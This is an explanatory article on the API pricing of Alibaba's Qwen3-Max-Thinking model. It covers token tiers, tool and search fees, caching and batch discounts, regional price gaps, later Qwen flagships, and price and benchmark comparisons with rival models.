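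Developers could limit this risk with the thinking_budget setting, which caps the number of reasoning tokens. For example, a cap of 4,000 tokens limited the cost of reasoning to 2.4 cents in the lowest tier. When the model reaches the cap, it stops reasoning and starts its answer. In Alibaba Cloud's "Who are you?" example, a 50-token cap harmlessly cuts the reasoning off mid-sentence, but on a hard problem the model might have to answer before it has found the solution.

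Each API reply included the number of reasoning tokens, so a company could run a few hundred of its own questions, see how long the reasoning usually was, and set the cap a little above that. It could also limit how many tokens each sub-workspace, a division of its account, used in a given time. Alibaba's spending alerts were weaker protection because they notified the customer but did not stop requests.

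### The jump at 32K tokens

Because one price applied to the whole request, the bill jumped when the input crossed into a new tier. These requests each have 5,000 output tokens:

| Input tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | $0.0384 | $0.0300 | $0.0684 |
| 33,000 | $0.0792 | $0.0600 | $0.1392 |

The last 1,000 input tokens, about 770 words, doubled the bill. The step at 128K was milder, because both prices rose by only 25%.

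A developer whose requests were slightly too long could save money by trimming or splitting them. A 40,000-token report with 5,000 tokens of output cost 15.6 cents in one request. Split into two equal requests, each with its own 5,000 tokens of output, it cost 10.8 cents. Because each request would contain only half the report, splitting would work for listing every company the report mentions, but not for checking whether its conclusion contradicts its introduction.

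In February 2026, Alibaba probably used K to mean 1,024, which would put the lowest tier's 32K limit at 32,768 tokens. The top tier ended at 252K, and the longest input Alibaba accepted was 258,048 tokens, which is exactly 252 × 1,024. If K had meant 1,000, the longest inputs would have had no listed price.

By September, Alibaba Cloud had defined K as 1,000, so the lowest tier ended at 32,000 input tokens. Developers who stayed within that limit paid the lowest price under either definition.

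### Why long conversations cost more

The API's standard chat format requires a program to resend the earlier conversation with each new message so that the model can take it into account. Alibaba Cloud charged for those earlier messages and replies as new input every time.

Suppose a user sends ten messages of 500 tokens each, and the model responds to each with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. With each new message, the program resends the earlier messages and answers but not the reasoning. The user writes 5,000 tokens in total, but the company running the program pays for 72,500 input tokens, which cost 8.7 cents. The 50,000 output tokens, including the reasoning, cost 30 cents.

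At this pace, the conversation enters the second tier at the 23rd message, when the input reaches 33,500 tokens. That message costs 14 cents, about twice as much as the one before it. A company running a customer service chat could avoid this by replacing older messages with a short summary or starting a new conversation when the customer changes the subject.

### Fees for search and other tools

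Web search cost $10 per 1,000 calls, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Web search*, a guide updated the day after the launch. In mainland China the fee was about 57 cents per 1,000 calls. Alibaba also added text from the pages it found to the model's input and charged for that text at the ordinary token price.

One of the guide's sample requests is a three-word question to qwen3-max about Alibaba's stock price. After one search, the request had used 2,004 input tokens and 203 output tokens, which cost about a third of a cent at the starting prices. The search fee made up almost three-quarters of the request's total cost.

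The model determined when to search, so customers also could not know the cost of searches in advance, although the API reported the number of searches afterwards.

In thinking mode, developers could choose between two search strategies at the same price. The "agent" strategy could search several times and combine the results, and "agent_max" added the web extractor. Alibaba described agent_max as a limited-time offer, which VentureBeat took as a sign that its price might rise.

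The web extractor and the code interpreter were free for a limited time, but Alibaba gave no end date. The code interpreter was still free on 17 March 2026, when Alibaba last updated the Alibaba Cloud page *Code interpreter*.

The tools themselves were free, but customers still paid for the tokens involved. To use the web extractor through the Responses API, one of the request formats Alibaba accepted, developers also had to turn on web search and thinking mode, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Web extractor*. A request that used this free tool could therefore also incur search fees and charges for a good deal of reasoning.

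The code interpreter raised token use in a less obvious way. In Alibaba Cloud's example, a user asks for 123 to the power of 21:

1. The model reads 287 input tokens, reasons about the problem and writes a one-line program.
2. Alibaba runs the program and returns the result to the model.
3. The model reads another 447 input tokens, which apparently include the original request and its own first output as well as the result.
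4. The model reasons again and writes the answer.

Alibaba adds up the tokens from both passes, for a total of 734 input and 263 output tokens, which cost about a quarter of a cent. But in a long data analysis, the model may run code many times and must process more input on each pass.

### Discounts for repeated input and batches

Alibaba charged less for repeated input and for work that could wait, but only if the request used certain model names.

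Many programs start every request with the same text, such as a product manual. With context caching, Alibaba keeps that text in processed form and charges less when the program sends it again. Output costs the same as before. Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache* describes two main kinds, shown here with prices for the lowest tier:

| | Explicit cache | Implicit cache |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The developer marks the text | Automatically |
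| Storing the text, per million tokens | $1.50 | $1.20, the normal price |
| Reusing it, per million tokens | $0.12 | $0.24 |
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens |
| How long it lasts | 5 minutes, renewed with each use | Not guaranteed |

Storing text in an explicit cache costs 25% more than sending it normally, but reusing it costs 90% less, so the cache saves money the first time a program reuses the text.

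For a reasoning model, though, caching may reduce the total bill only modestly. A company might ask 100 questions about a 20,000-token manual, never more than five minutes apart, and get 9,000 tokens of reasoning and answer each time. An explicit cache would cut the cost of sending the manual from $2.40 to $0.27, but the output would still cost $5.40, so the total would fall by only 27%.

In February 2026, qwen3-max and qwen3-max-2026-01-23 pointed to the same model in the International service. The March list of models with explicit caching included qwen3-max but not the dated snapshot, and implicit caching did not support snapshots. A developer who repeated a lot of input therefore had to choose between the caching discount and a version that would not change.

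The session cache may have been an exception. Alibaba offered it for conversations through the Responses API, at the same prices as the explicit cache. In January, the dated snapshot was the only International model that worked with that API, but it is unclear whether the session cache covered it.

The other discount was for batches. A customer could submit a file of requests, which Alibaba processed at off-peak times for half the normal price, according to Alibaba Cloud's guide to the service, *OpenAI compatible*. This suited jobs where nobody was waiting for each answer, such as classifying a year of customer complaints.

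International customers apparently could not get this discount on the January model. In its February list, Alibaba Cloud offered half-price batches for qwen3-max only in mainland China. It offered them to International customers for "qwen-max", but that was an older model from the Qwen2.5 generation. International customers therefore probably couldn't use batches to get around the rate limits on Qwen3-Max-Thinking either.

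Even in mainland China, the discount seems to have applied only to the undated name, qwen3-max. A later edition of Alibaba Cloud's guide *OpenAI-compatible* lists that name among the models available for batch processing in Beijing, but not the January snapshot.

| Discount | qwen3-max-2026-01-23 | qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit or implicit cache, International | No | Yes |
| Half-price batches, International | No | No |
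| Half-price batches, mainland China | No | Yes |

Customers could not combine the two discounts on the same request, so a mainland company that repeatedly sent the same long manual had to work out which discount saved more. For a reasoning model, the batch discount usually saved more because it also halved the output price.

### The free quota and prepaid plans

New International customers may have received a 90-day free quota of more than 1 million tokens per model. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud described the quota for qwen3-max as 1 million tokens "for input and output each", worth $7.20 at the starting prices. But its *Free quota for new users* shows a single counter of 1 million tokens per model.

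For a reasoning model, having separate quotas for input and output instead of a single quota makes little difference, because the output quota would run out long before the input quota. At 2,000 input and 9,000 output tokens per request, separate quotas would cover 111 requests and a single quota would cover 90.

Each model name had its own free quota. Alibaba gives the example of qwen-max and qwen-max-latest, and the February price list shows separate quotas for qwen3-max and the January snapshot. A developer could probably get twice as much free use of the January model by using both names.

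The quota covered only tokens in real-time requests, not batches. Search fees were probably due from the first search, since Alibaba charged for searches by the call. Alibaba notified customers when they had 20% of the quota left and again when it ran out. Customers who turned on the "Free quota only" setting could not turn it off until they had used up the quota, which could interrupt a company's move from testing to a live product.

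Alibaba also sold prepaid "savings plans" for its language models, in amounts from $10 to $50,000. Alibaba Cloud applied this credit after the free quota and before charging the customer's account balance. Plans of up to $100 were valid for three months and larger ones for six.

Alibaba listed no discount for these plans, despite their name. It did list discounts of 2% to 10% on larger plans for Wan, its image and video models. On the published terms, a customer who bought a language model plan gained little and risked having credit expire unused.

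### What a research task with ten searches cost

A company asks the model to compare the delivery terms of ten suppliers, and the model runs one search for each. The company uses the January snapshot, so it gets no cache or batch discount. Assume the following:

- The question and the instructions for the tools take up 1,000 tokens.
- Before each search, the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning.
- Each search adds 1,500 tokens of web text.
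- After the last search, the model writes another 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 1,500-token answer.

If search works like the code interpreter, the model rereads everything so far on each pass. It reads 1,000 tokens before the first search, 3,000 before the second, and 21,000 when it writes the answer. Over 11 passes, that comes to 121,000 input tokens. The output is 8,000 tokens.

| Item | Amount | Cost at lowest tier | Cost at second tier |
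|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 121,000 tokens | $0.1452 | $0.2904 |
| Output | 8,000 tokens | $0.0480 | $0.0960 |
| Web searches | 10 | $0.1000 | $0.1000 |
| Web extractor, code interpreter | Any | Free | Free |
| **Total** | | **$0.2932** | **$0.4864** |

The column that applies depends on the price tier, which Alibaba set by the total input in a request. The total here is well over 32K tokens, although the model never reads more than 21,000 at once. Taken literally, the rule puts the task in the second tier, at 49 cents.

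The lower figure, 29 cents, seems more likely. Tasks with longer web pages can easily exceed 252K input tokens in total, and Alibaba listed no price for requests that large, so it probably set the tier separately for each pass. Alibaba did not explain this, so a developer planning thousands of such tasks would have been wise to run a few first and check the bill.

The length of the web pages affected the cost more than the search fee did. If each search adds 9,500 tokens of text instead of 1,500, the model reads 561,000 input tokens across the ten searches, and its later passes fall into the second pricing tier. The total is then about $1.45, including the same 10-cent search fee.

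## How did the price compare with Alibaba's other prices?

Alibaba charged International customers about three to five times as much for Qwen3-Max-Thinking as it charged customers in mainland China. The International price per token was the same as for the September 2025 version, which had no thinking mode. Three weeks after the launch, Alibaba released a middle-tier model at a third of the input price and 40% of the output price, and described it as equally good at text. By November 2026, its flagship cost nearly the same in Singapore and Beijing, mainly because the mainland price had risen.

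### International and mainland prices

In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed these prices for the January snapshot, in dollars per million tokens:

| Input tokens in the request | Input, International | Input, mainland | Output, International | Output, mainland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $1.20 | $0.359 | $6.00 | $1.434 |
| Over 32K, up to 128K | $2.40 | $0.574 | $12.00 | $2.294 |
| Over 128K, up to 252K | $3.00 | $1.004 | $15.00 | $4.014 |

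At the starting prices, International customers paid 3.3 times as much as mainland customers for input and 4.2 times as much for output. The gap was widest in the middle tier, at 4.2 times for input and 5.2 times for output, because the International price doubled above 32K tokens while the mainland price rose by only 60%.

The gap in output prices mattered more, since reasoning makes up most of the bill. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 9,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost 5.6 cents in the International mode and 1.4 cents in the mainland mode. A company sending 100,000 such requests a month would have paid $5,640 in the International mode and about $1,360 in the mainland mode.

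Customers had to let Alibaba store and process their data in mainland China to get the lower price, as the Hong Kong Polytechnic University apparently did. OpenRouter's discounted price of $0.78 and $3.90 was still more than twice the mainland price.

Large regional price gaps were normal for Alibaba. In October 2025, input to Qwen-Plus, the middle tier, cost $0.40 in Singapore and $0.115 in Beijing, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs* (2025). Singapore's price was 3.5 times Beijing's, and the ratio was the same for output in thinking mode. For Qwen-Flash, the cheapest tier, input cost 2.3 times as much in Singapore.

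### Why did International customers pay more?

Alibaba gave no reason in its price lists, so any explanation is conjecture.

One possibility is that running the model was cheaper in mainland China. The list that Alibaba Cloud published on 1 April 2026 fits this idea. By then it sold the model name qwen3-max in five deployment modes, with these starting prices:

| Mode | Could Alibaba process data in mainland China? | Input | Output |
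|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Yes | $0.359 | $1.434 |
| Global | Yes | $0.359 | $1.434 |
| International | No | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| Hong Kong | No | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| EU | No | $1.20 | $6.00 |

Customers paid the low price if Alibaba was allowed to process their requests in mainland China, even if those requests arrived in Virginia or Frankfurt. This was not yet the case in February, when the Global mode still cost $1.20 and $6.00 although Alibaba could already process that mode's data anywhere.

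Computing costs are also unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Later in 2026, Alibaba sold another Max model in Singapore for only 8% more than in Beijing, and computing costs in the two places can't have converged that quickly. Alibaba may have cut prices more in its home market, where other Chinese developers were competing for the same customers.

### The low price in the Global mode

The Global mode's new price did not apply to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, because the name qwen3-max still led to the September version there.

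The price also depended on which name a customer used. A developer might request the same September version by its dated name, qwen3-max-2025-09-23, to keep a product's behavior stable, but under that name it cost $0.861 and $3.441, or 2.4 times as much.

The older preview, which could reason, also cost $0.861 for input and $3.441 for output in the Global mode. Those prices were 28% and 43% lower than the January model's in Singapore.

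### What the September 2025 version cost

International customers paid the same price per token for the new thinking mode as for the September version, which had cost $1.20 and $6.00 in the lowest tier. Prices for longer requests were also the same.

Alibaba could have charged more for thinking, as it did with Qwen-Plus, which cost international customers $1.20 per million output tokens with thinking off and $4.00 with it on.

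In mainland China, the January snapshot was 58% cheaper than the September version in the lowest tier, 60% cheaper in the middle tier and 53% cheaper in the top tier. The September version had cost $0.861 for input and $3.441 for output in the lowest tier.

Alibaba probably made this cut in two steps. The detailed price table in the February list has the new prices, but a summary at the top, most likely out of date, still shows mainland starting prices of $0.459 and $1.836 for Qwen-Max. If so, Alibaba first cut the price by about 47%, some time after late October, and then by another 22%.

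The regional gap was so wide by February because Alibaba had cut the mainland price twice and left the International price unchanged. Before those cuts, in October 2025, the September version cost only 1.4 times as much for input in Singapore as in Beijing, and 1.7 times as much for output.

The cuts did not apply to the September version under its dated name. In February, mainland customers still using that snapshot paid $0.861 and $3.441, more than twice the price of a newer model that could also reason.

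### Qwen3.5-Plus, three weeks later

On 16 February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Plus, the middle-tier model of its next generation. Alibaba Cloud described it as "on par with Qwen3 Max" on text, and unlike Qwen3-Max, it also accepted images and video. International prices started at $0.40 for input and $2.40 for output.

The difference was larger for long requests, because Qwen3.5-Plus kept its starting price up to 256K input tokens. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens cost 30 cents on the January model and 5.2 cents on Qwen3.5-Plus. Above 256K, the price of Qwen3.5-Plus tripled to $1.20 per million input tokens and $7.20 per million output tokens, but the January model couldn't accept requests that long.

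Alibaba announced an even lower price, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as 0.8 yuan ($0.12) per million tokens. That price applied to input in the lowest tier in mainland China. Output cost 4.8 yuan, six times as much, and international customers paid more for both.

The claim of equal quality is Alibaba's own, and the company's April list weakened it slightly. In that list, Alibaba Cloud still recommended Qwen3-Max as its "most capable" model for complex tasks, but it also called Qwen3.5-Plus comparable on text, faster and more cost-effective. In Alibaba's published benchmarks, Qwen3.5 was well ahead of Qwen3-Max-Thinking at using tools. A developer starting a new project in March therefore had little reason to pay for Qwen3-Max-Thinking without first trying the cheaper model.

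Alibaba turned thinking on by default for Qwen3.5-Plus, so developers who had been getting direct answers from Qwen3-Max would start paying for reasoning tokens when they switched, unless they turned thinking off.

### The flagships that followed

Alibaba released three more flagships by the end of November 2026. These are their International prices per million tokens:

| Model | Available from | Input | Output |
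|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January 2026 | $1.20 to $3.00 | $6.00 to $15.00 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | $1.50 | $4.50 |

The dollar prices of the two middle models come from *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Stan reported Qwen4-Max's input price, and *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price tracker ModelIndex, lists both its input and output prices. EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026) matches these figures.

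The starting price for input more than doubled between January and May, then fell with each new flagship. In November it was still 25% higher than in January, but output was 25% cheaper.

Cached input also cost less with Qwen4-Max. TrustList's *Qwen4-Max*, a page in a software directory, lists it at $0.075 per million tokens. The lowest rate for Qwen3-Max had been $0.12.

International customers did lose the free quota. By September, Alibaba Cloud offered free tokens only in Beijing.

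### One price for requests of any length

Starting with Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba stopped charging more per token for long requests to its flagship models. The rates were the same for requests of any length, up to the models' limit of one million input tokens.

The change came between two spring releases, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview still had two price tiers. In Beijing, it cost 9 yuan for input and 54 yuan for output up to 128K input tokens, and 15 and 90 yuan above that.

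Whether the single price saved International customers money depended on the length of their requests. Customers who moved from the January model to Qwen3.7-Max paid more than twice as much for input and 25% more for output on short requests. On requests with more than 128K input tokens, they paid 17% less for input and half as much for output. The single price also removed the jump at 32K tokens, so developers no longer had to trim requests to stay below that limit.

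Most of Alibaba's cheaper models kept tiered pricing. In the November list, Alibaba Cloud charged three times as much per token for Qwen3.7-Plus once the input passed 256K tokens. Among the Flash models, only the newest, Qwen3.8-Flash, had a single price.

### How the regional gap closed

The gap between Singapore and Beijing did not shrink steadily. The September and November lists from Alibaba Cloud give both prices in yuan per million tokens, with input first and output second:

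| Model | Beijing | Singapore | Singapore price ÷ Beijing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January snapshot, up to 32K | 2.5 / 10 | 8.807 / 44.035 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, up to 128K | 9 / 54 | 9.742 / 58.455 | 1.08 / 1.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 12 / 36 | 18.736 / 56.207 | 1.56 / 1.56 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12 / 36 | 14.988 / 44.965 | 1.25 / 1.25 |
| Qwen4-Max | 10 / 30 | 10.938 / 32.813 | 1.09 / 1.09 |

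The gap nearly disappeared with Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, returned with Qwen3.7-Max, and then narrowed again to 9% for Qwen4-Max.

In dollars, the gap for Qwen4-Max was only about 6%. TrustList gives the Beijing prices as $1.413 and $4.24, against $1.50 and $4.50 internationally. The gap differs in yuan because Alibaba seems to have used different exchange rates, about 7.1 yuan to the dollar for Beijing and 7.3 for Singapore. For the same reason, the January model's gap is slightly larger in yuan than in dollars.

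The prices converged mostly because they rose in mainland China. From the January snapshot to Qwen4-Max, the starting price in Beijing rose fourfold for input and threefold for output. Even the January model's top tier, at 7 yuan for input and 28 yuan for output, was cheaper than Qwen4-Max. In Singapore, the starting price also rose for input but fell for output.

Mainland customers could avoid the increase for a while. In September, Alibaba still sold the January snapshot in Beijing for 2.5 and 10 yuan, alongside two newer flagships at 12 and 36 yuan. After Alibaba dropped the snapshot from the list, the closest-priced model with a thinking mode was the mid-tier Qwen3.7-Plus, at 2 and 8 yuan before a temporary 20% discount.

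Alibaba also charged Beijing's price for Qwen4-Max, 10 and 30 yuan, for Global processing of requests sent to Virginia, Frankfurt, Tokyo or Hong Kong. Customers who wanted processing only in the United States paid the Singapore price. So by November, keeping data out of mainland China added about 9% to the bill for the flagship, whereas it had multiplied the bill for the January model by about four.

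### The same request on the January model and Qwen4-Max

Take a request with 100,000 input tokens, such as a long book, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. On the January model it falls in the middle tier. International customers paid:

- **January model:** 100,000 input tokens at $2.40 per million, plus 5,000 output tokens at $12.00 per million, which comes to 30 cents.
- **Qwen4-Max:** the same tokens at $1.50 and $4.50, which comes to about 17 cents.

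The newer model, Qwen4-Max, was 43% cheaper for this request. In Beijing it was more expensive, at 1.15 yuan (about 16 cents) compared with 0.48 yuan (about 7 cents) for the January model.

International customers saved less on short questions. The price of the request with 2,000 input tokens and 9,000 output tokens fell from 5.6 cents to 4.4 cents. For requests with up to 32K input tokens, Qwen4-Max was cheaper unless the input was more than five times as long as the output. For example, sorting long emails into categories with thinking off would have cost more on the newer model.

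### Why the price per token can mislead

These comparisons assume that both models use the same number of tokens, but Alibaba's flagships did not. Qwen3.8-Max cost 20% less per token than Qwen3.7-Max, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that its average cost per task in Artificial Analysis' tests was $1.13, up from $0.54. If the mix of input and output stayed the same, it used about 2.6 times as many tokens per task, but it also scored much higher, 58 against 47.

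Qwen4-Max, by contrast, was cheaper to use than Qwen3.8-Max. The average cost of a task on Work360, Alibaba's own benchmark, fell from 26.58 yuan to 11.16 yuan, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Qwen4-Max's lower Beijing prices alone would have reduced the cost only to about 22 yuan, so the model probably also used around half as many tokens.

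The closest comparison for the January model is Qwen3.7-Max. Artificial Analysis counted 86 million output tokens when it tested the January model, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives roughly 97 million for the later one. At International starting prices, that output would have cost about $516 for the January model and $728 for Qwen3.7-Max. This is an increase of about 41%, compared with a 25% increase in the price per output token, though the tests may have changed between January and May.

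## Was the model cheap compared with its rivals?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking was cheaper than the American flagship models but more expensive than its closest Chinese rivals. For short requests, it cost 31% to 76% less per token than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It cost twice as much as Kimi K2.5 and more than four times as much as DeepSeek V3.2, although both scored higher in independent tests that Artificial Analysis published three days after the launch.

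### List prices in January 2026

The table gives each developer's price per million tokens in late January. Alibaba's is its International starting price. The last two columns show the cost of two sample requests, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens. One is a short question with 2,000 input tokens and 9,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, and the other is a long document with 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens.

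| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Short question | Long document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | $0.28 | $0.42 | 0.4 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | $0.60 | $3.00 | 2.8 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Alibaba, China | $1.20 | $6.00 | 5.6 cents | 30.0 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | $2.00 | $12.00 | 11.2 cents | 26.0 cents |
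| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, US | $1.75 | $14.00 | 13.0 cents | 24.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, US | $5.00 | $25.00 | 23.5 cents | 62.5 cents |

Four of the rivals' prices come from the sellers, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*, Google's *Start building with Gemini 3*, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* and Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing*. The DeepSeek price comes from VentureBeat, which lists it under V3.2-Exp, the experimental predecessor of V3.2.

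OpenAI had recently charged 1.4 times as much for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5.1, which the software developer Simon Willison called "a rare increase". Anthropic had recently made its top model much cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. Alibaba had not changed its International price since September, so its price advantage over OpenAI had grown and its advantage over Anthropic had shrunk.

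GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both cheaper than Qwen3-Max-Thinking for the long document, because Alibaba doubled its starting price for the whole request when the input exceeded 32K tokens. Above 128K, Qwen3-Max-Thinking cost $3.00 for input and $15.00 for output, both more than GPT-5.2. Google kept Gemini 3 Pro at its starting price up to 200K input tokens, then charged $4.00 and $18.00. Only Claude Opus 4.5 cost more than Alibaba's model at every length.

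The rivals also charged less for repeated input. OpenAI charged $0.175 per million tokens for cached input, and Moonshot AI charged $0.10. International customers who used the dated January snapshot apparently paid the full price for repeated input.

### Was the pricing "aggressive"?

VentureBeat called the pricing "aggressive" and wrote that it undercut "many legacy flagship models". "Aggressive" is fair for short requests if the rivals are American flagships, but "legacy" describes those flagships poorly. GPT-5.2 was less than seven weeks old when Alibaba launched its model.

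VentureBeat's table also includes cheaper models from American companies. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.00 and $5.00, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cost $0.20 and $0.50. These were smaller or faster models, so their makers were not offering them as equals of GPT-5.2, but they show that Alibaba was not undercutting the whole American market. The table does not include Kimi K2.5, which was released the day after Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

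Another problem with the table is that it adds the input and output prices together and calls the result "Total Cost". On that measure, Qwen3-Max-Thinking costs $7.20, GPT-5.2 $15.75 and DeepSeek $0.70. Each figure is the price of a job with one million input tokens and one million output tokens, but few real jobs use equal amounts of both.

Summarizing a long email or report might take 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. That request costs 3.0 cents with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, 4.9 cents with GPT-5.2 and 5.2 cents with Gemini 3 Pro. Alibaba's model is 39% cheaper than GPT-5.2 here, whereas adding each model's input and output prices together suggests a saving of 54%. Adding the prices also makes Gemini 3 Pro look cheaper than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 is cheaper whenever the input is more than eight times as long as the output, as it is here.

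The price ratio with DeepSeek varies even more. Qwen3-Max-Thinking costs about ten times as much as DeepSeek by VentureBeat's totals, five times as much for the summaries, and 13 times as much for the short question that needs a lot of reasoning.

Artificial Analysis instead uses a weighted average, with three parts input to one part output. Its *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives $1.20 for Kimi K2.5, and the same formula gives $2.40 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking at Alibaba's prices. An average is better than a sum, but this weighting suits chatbots that take in more tokens than they produce, and reasoning models often produce more than they take in. A fixed formula also can't account for one model needing more tokens than another to do the same work.

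### What Alibaba said about quality

A better model could justify a higher price than DeepSeek's. In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud said Qwen3-Max-Thinking was comparable to GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 19 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Alibaba published all the scores, including its rivals'.

"Comparable" is a reasonable summary of the table, but the American models come out slightly ahead:

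| Rival | Tests with scores for both | Qwen3-Max-Thinking higher | Rival higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 17 | 2 |

Many of the score gaps are small. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba's model scored 87.4, against 87.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 92.4 for GPT-5.2. Alibaba's model had the highest score on four tests, but one of these, the November round of the HMMT mathematics contest, has no score for GPT-5.2 or Claude.

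Alibaba's supporters most readily cite the model's result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With tools such as web search, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 49.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 45.5. Without tools, GPT-5.2 led by 35.5 to 30.2. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's advantage therefore came from how well it used its tools, and customers who wanted that advantage also had to pay Alibaba's search fee of one cent per call.

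Programming was a relative weakness. Alibaba's model scored 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. That was behind all three American flagships and two points ahead of DeepSeek. VentureBeat reported that the model excelled at coding, but its evidence was a score of 90.2 on Arena-Hard v2, which Alibaba lists as a test of instruction following and alignment.

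### Heavy mode

Alibaba reported even higher scores for heavy mode, which works on a problem in several rounds. The company compared it with parallel sampling, the usual method of combining many separate attempts.

| Benchmark | One ordinary response | Parallel sampling | Heavy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
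| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 |

On four of the five tests, most of the improvement over a single response came from running more attempts. Heavy mode added another 2.0 to 3.4 points.

Alibaba said heavy mode used roughly the same number of tokens as parallel sampling, which is itself expensive because it generates many responses to one question. VentureBeat nevertheless took this to mean that the scores rose without token costs rising sharply. Alibaba did not say how many attempts or rounds heavy mode used. For the short question in the price table, Qwen3-Max-Thinking would have cost more than a single GPT-5.2 response once it used 2.3 times as many tokens.

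API customers probably could not turn on heavy mode, since Alibaba's launch post lists no setting for it. A developer could have built something similar by sending a question several times and asking the model to compare its answers, paying full price for every token. For buyers of the standard API service, the relevant score to compare with rivals' is therefore 49.8, not 58.3.

### What Artificial Analysis found

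Artificial Analysis published its own results on 29 January 2026. Its Intelligence Index combined ten tests, half of them different from Alibaba's. Eight covered office work, customer service, operating a computer through text commands, scientific programming, physics research problems, long documents, factual knowledge and instruction following. The other two were GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The index gave equal weight to four categories, which The Decoder lists as agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability.

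| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking preview | 32 |

GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 are also Chinese models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored eight points higher than its preview but trailed the American flagships by eight to ten points, a much wider gap than Alibaba's table suggests.

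Qwen3-Max-Thinking also scored two points below DeepSeek V3.2, which it had beaten on 17 of Alibaba's 19 tests. The choice of tests probably explains most of this reversal. Five of Alibaba's tests also appear in some form in Artificial Analysis's set, and Alibaba's figures put its model ahead of DeepSeek on all five. DeepSeek's lead must therefore come mainly from the tests Alibaba left out, and Artificial Analysis's published results for two of those tests fit this explanation.

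The first is GDPval-AA, in which models do realistic office tasks, such as preparing a presentation, with access to a web browser and a command line. Models' work is compared to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 1170, up from 958 for the preview. DeepSeek was slightly ahead at 1186, but Kimi K2.5 scored 1316, which implies that it would win about 70% of direct comparisons with Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

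The second, AA-Omniscience, tests factual knowledge and penalizes made-up answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored -34, against -23 for DeepSeek and -11 for Kimi K2.5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) attributes Kimi's result mainly to its somewhat greater tendency to abstain from answering.

Alibaba's model did well on other benchmarks. It scored 26% on Humanity's Last Exam, double the preview's score and ahead of DeepSeek's 22%. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, it scored 71%, the best of the Chinese models compared and one point above Kimi K2.5. Alibaba had reported almost the same IFBench score, 70.9.

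### What a completed test cost

The cost of using a model also depends on how many tokens it generates. In the test, Qwen3-Max-Thinking generated 86 million output tokens, 79 million of them for reasoning, which cost $516 at $6.00 per million. The preview generated 30 million, which cost $180 at the same price per token, so the finished model cost nearly three times as much to run through the test.

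Kimi K2.5 generated slightly more output than Alibaba's model, 89 million tokens, but at $3.00 per million it cost $267, about half as much. It also scored seven points higher.

These sums leave out input, which can be a large part of the bill. The September version of Qwen3-Max, which had no thinking mode, generated only 13 million output tokens, which cost $78. But the whole test cost $196.60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so input made up around 60% of that.

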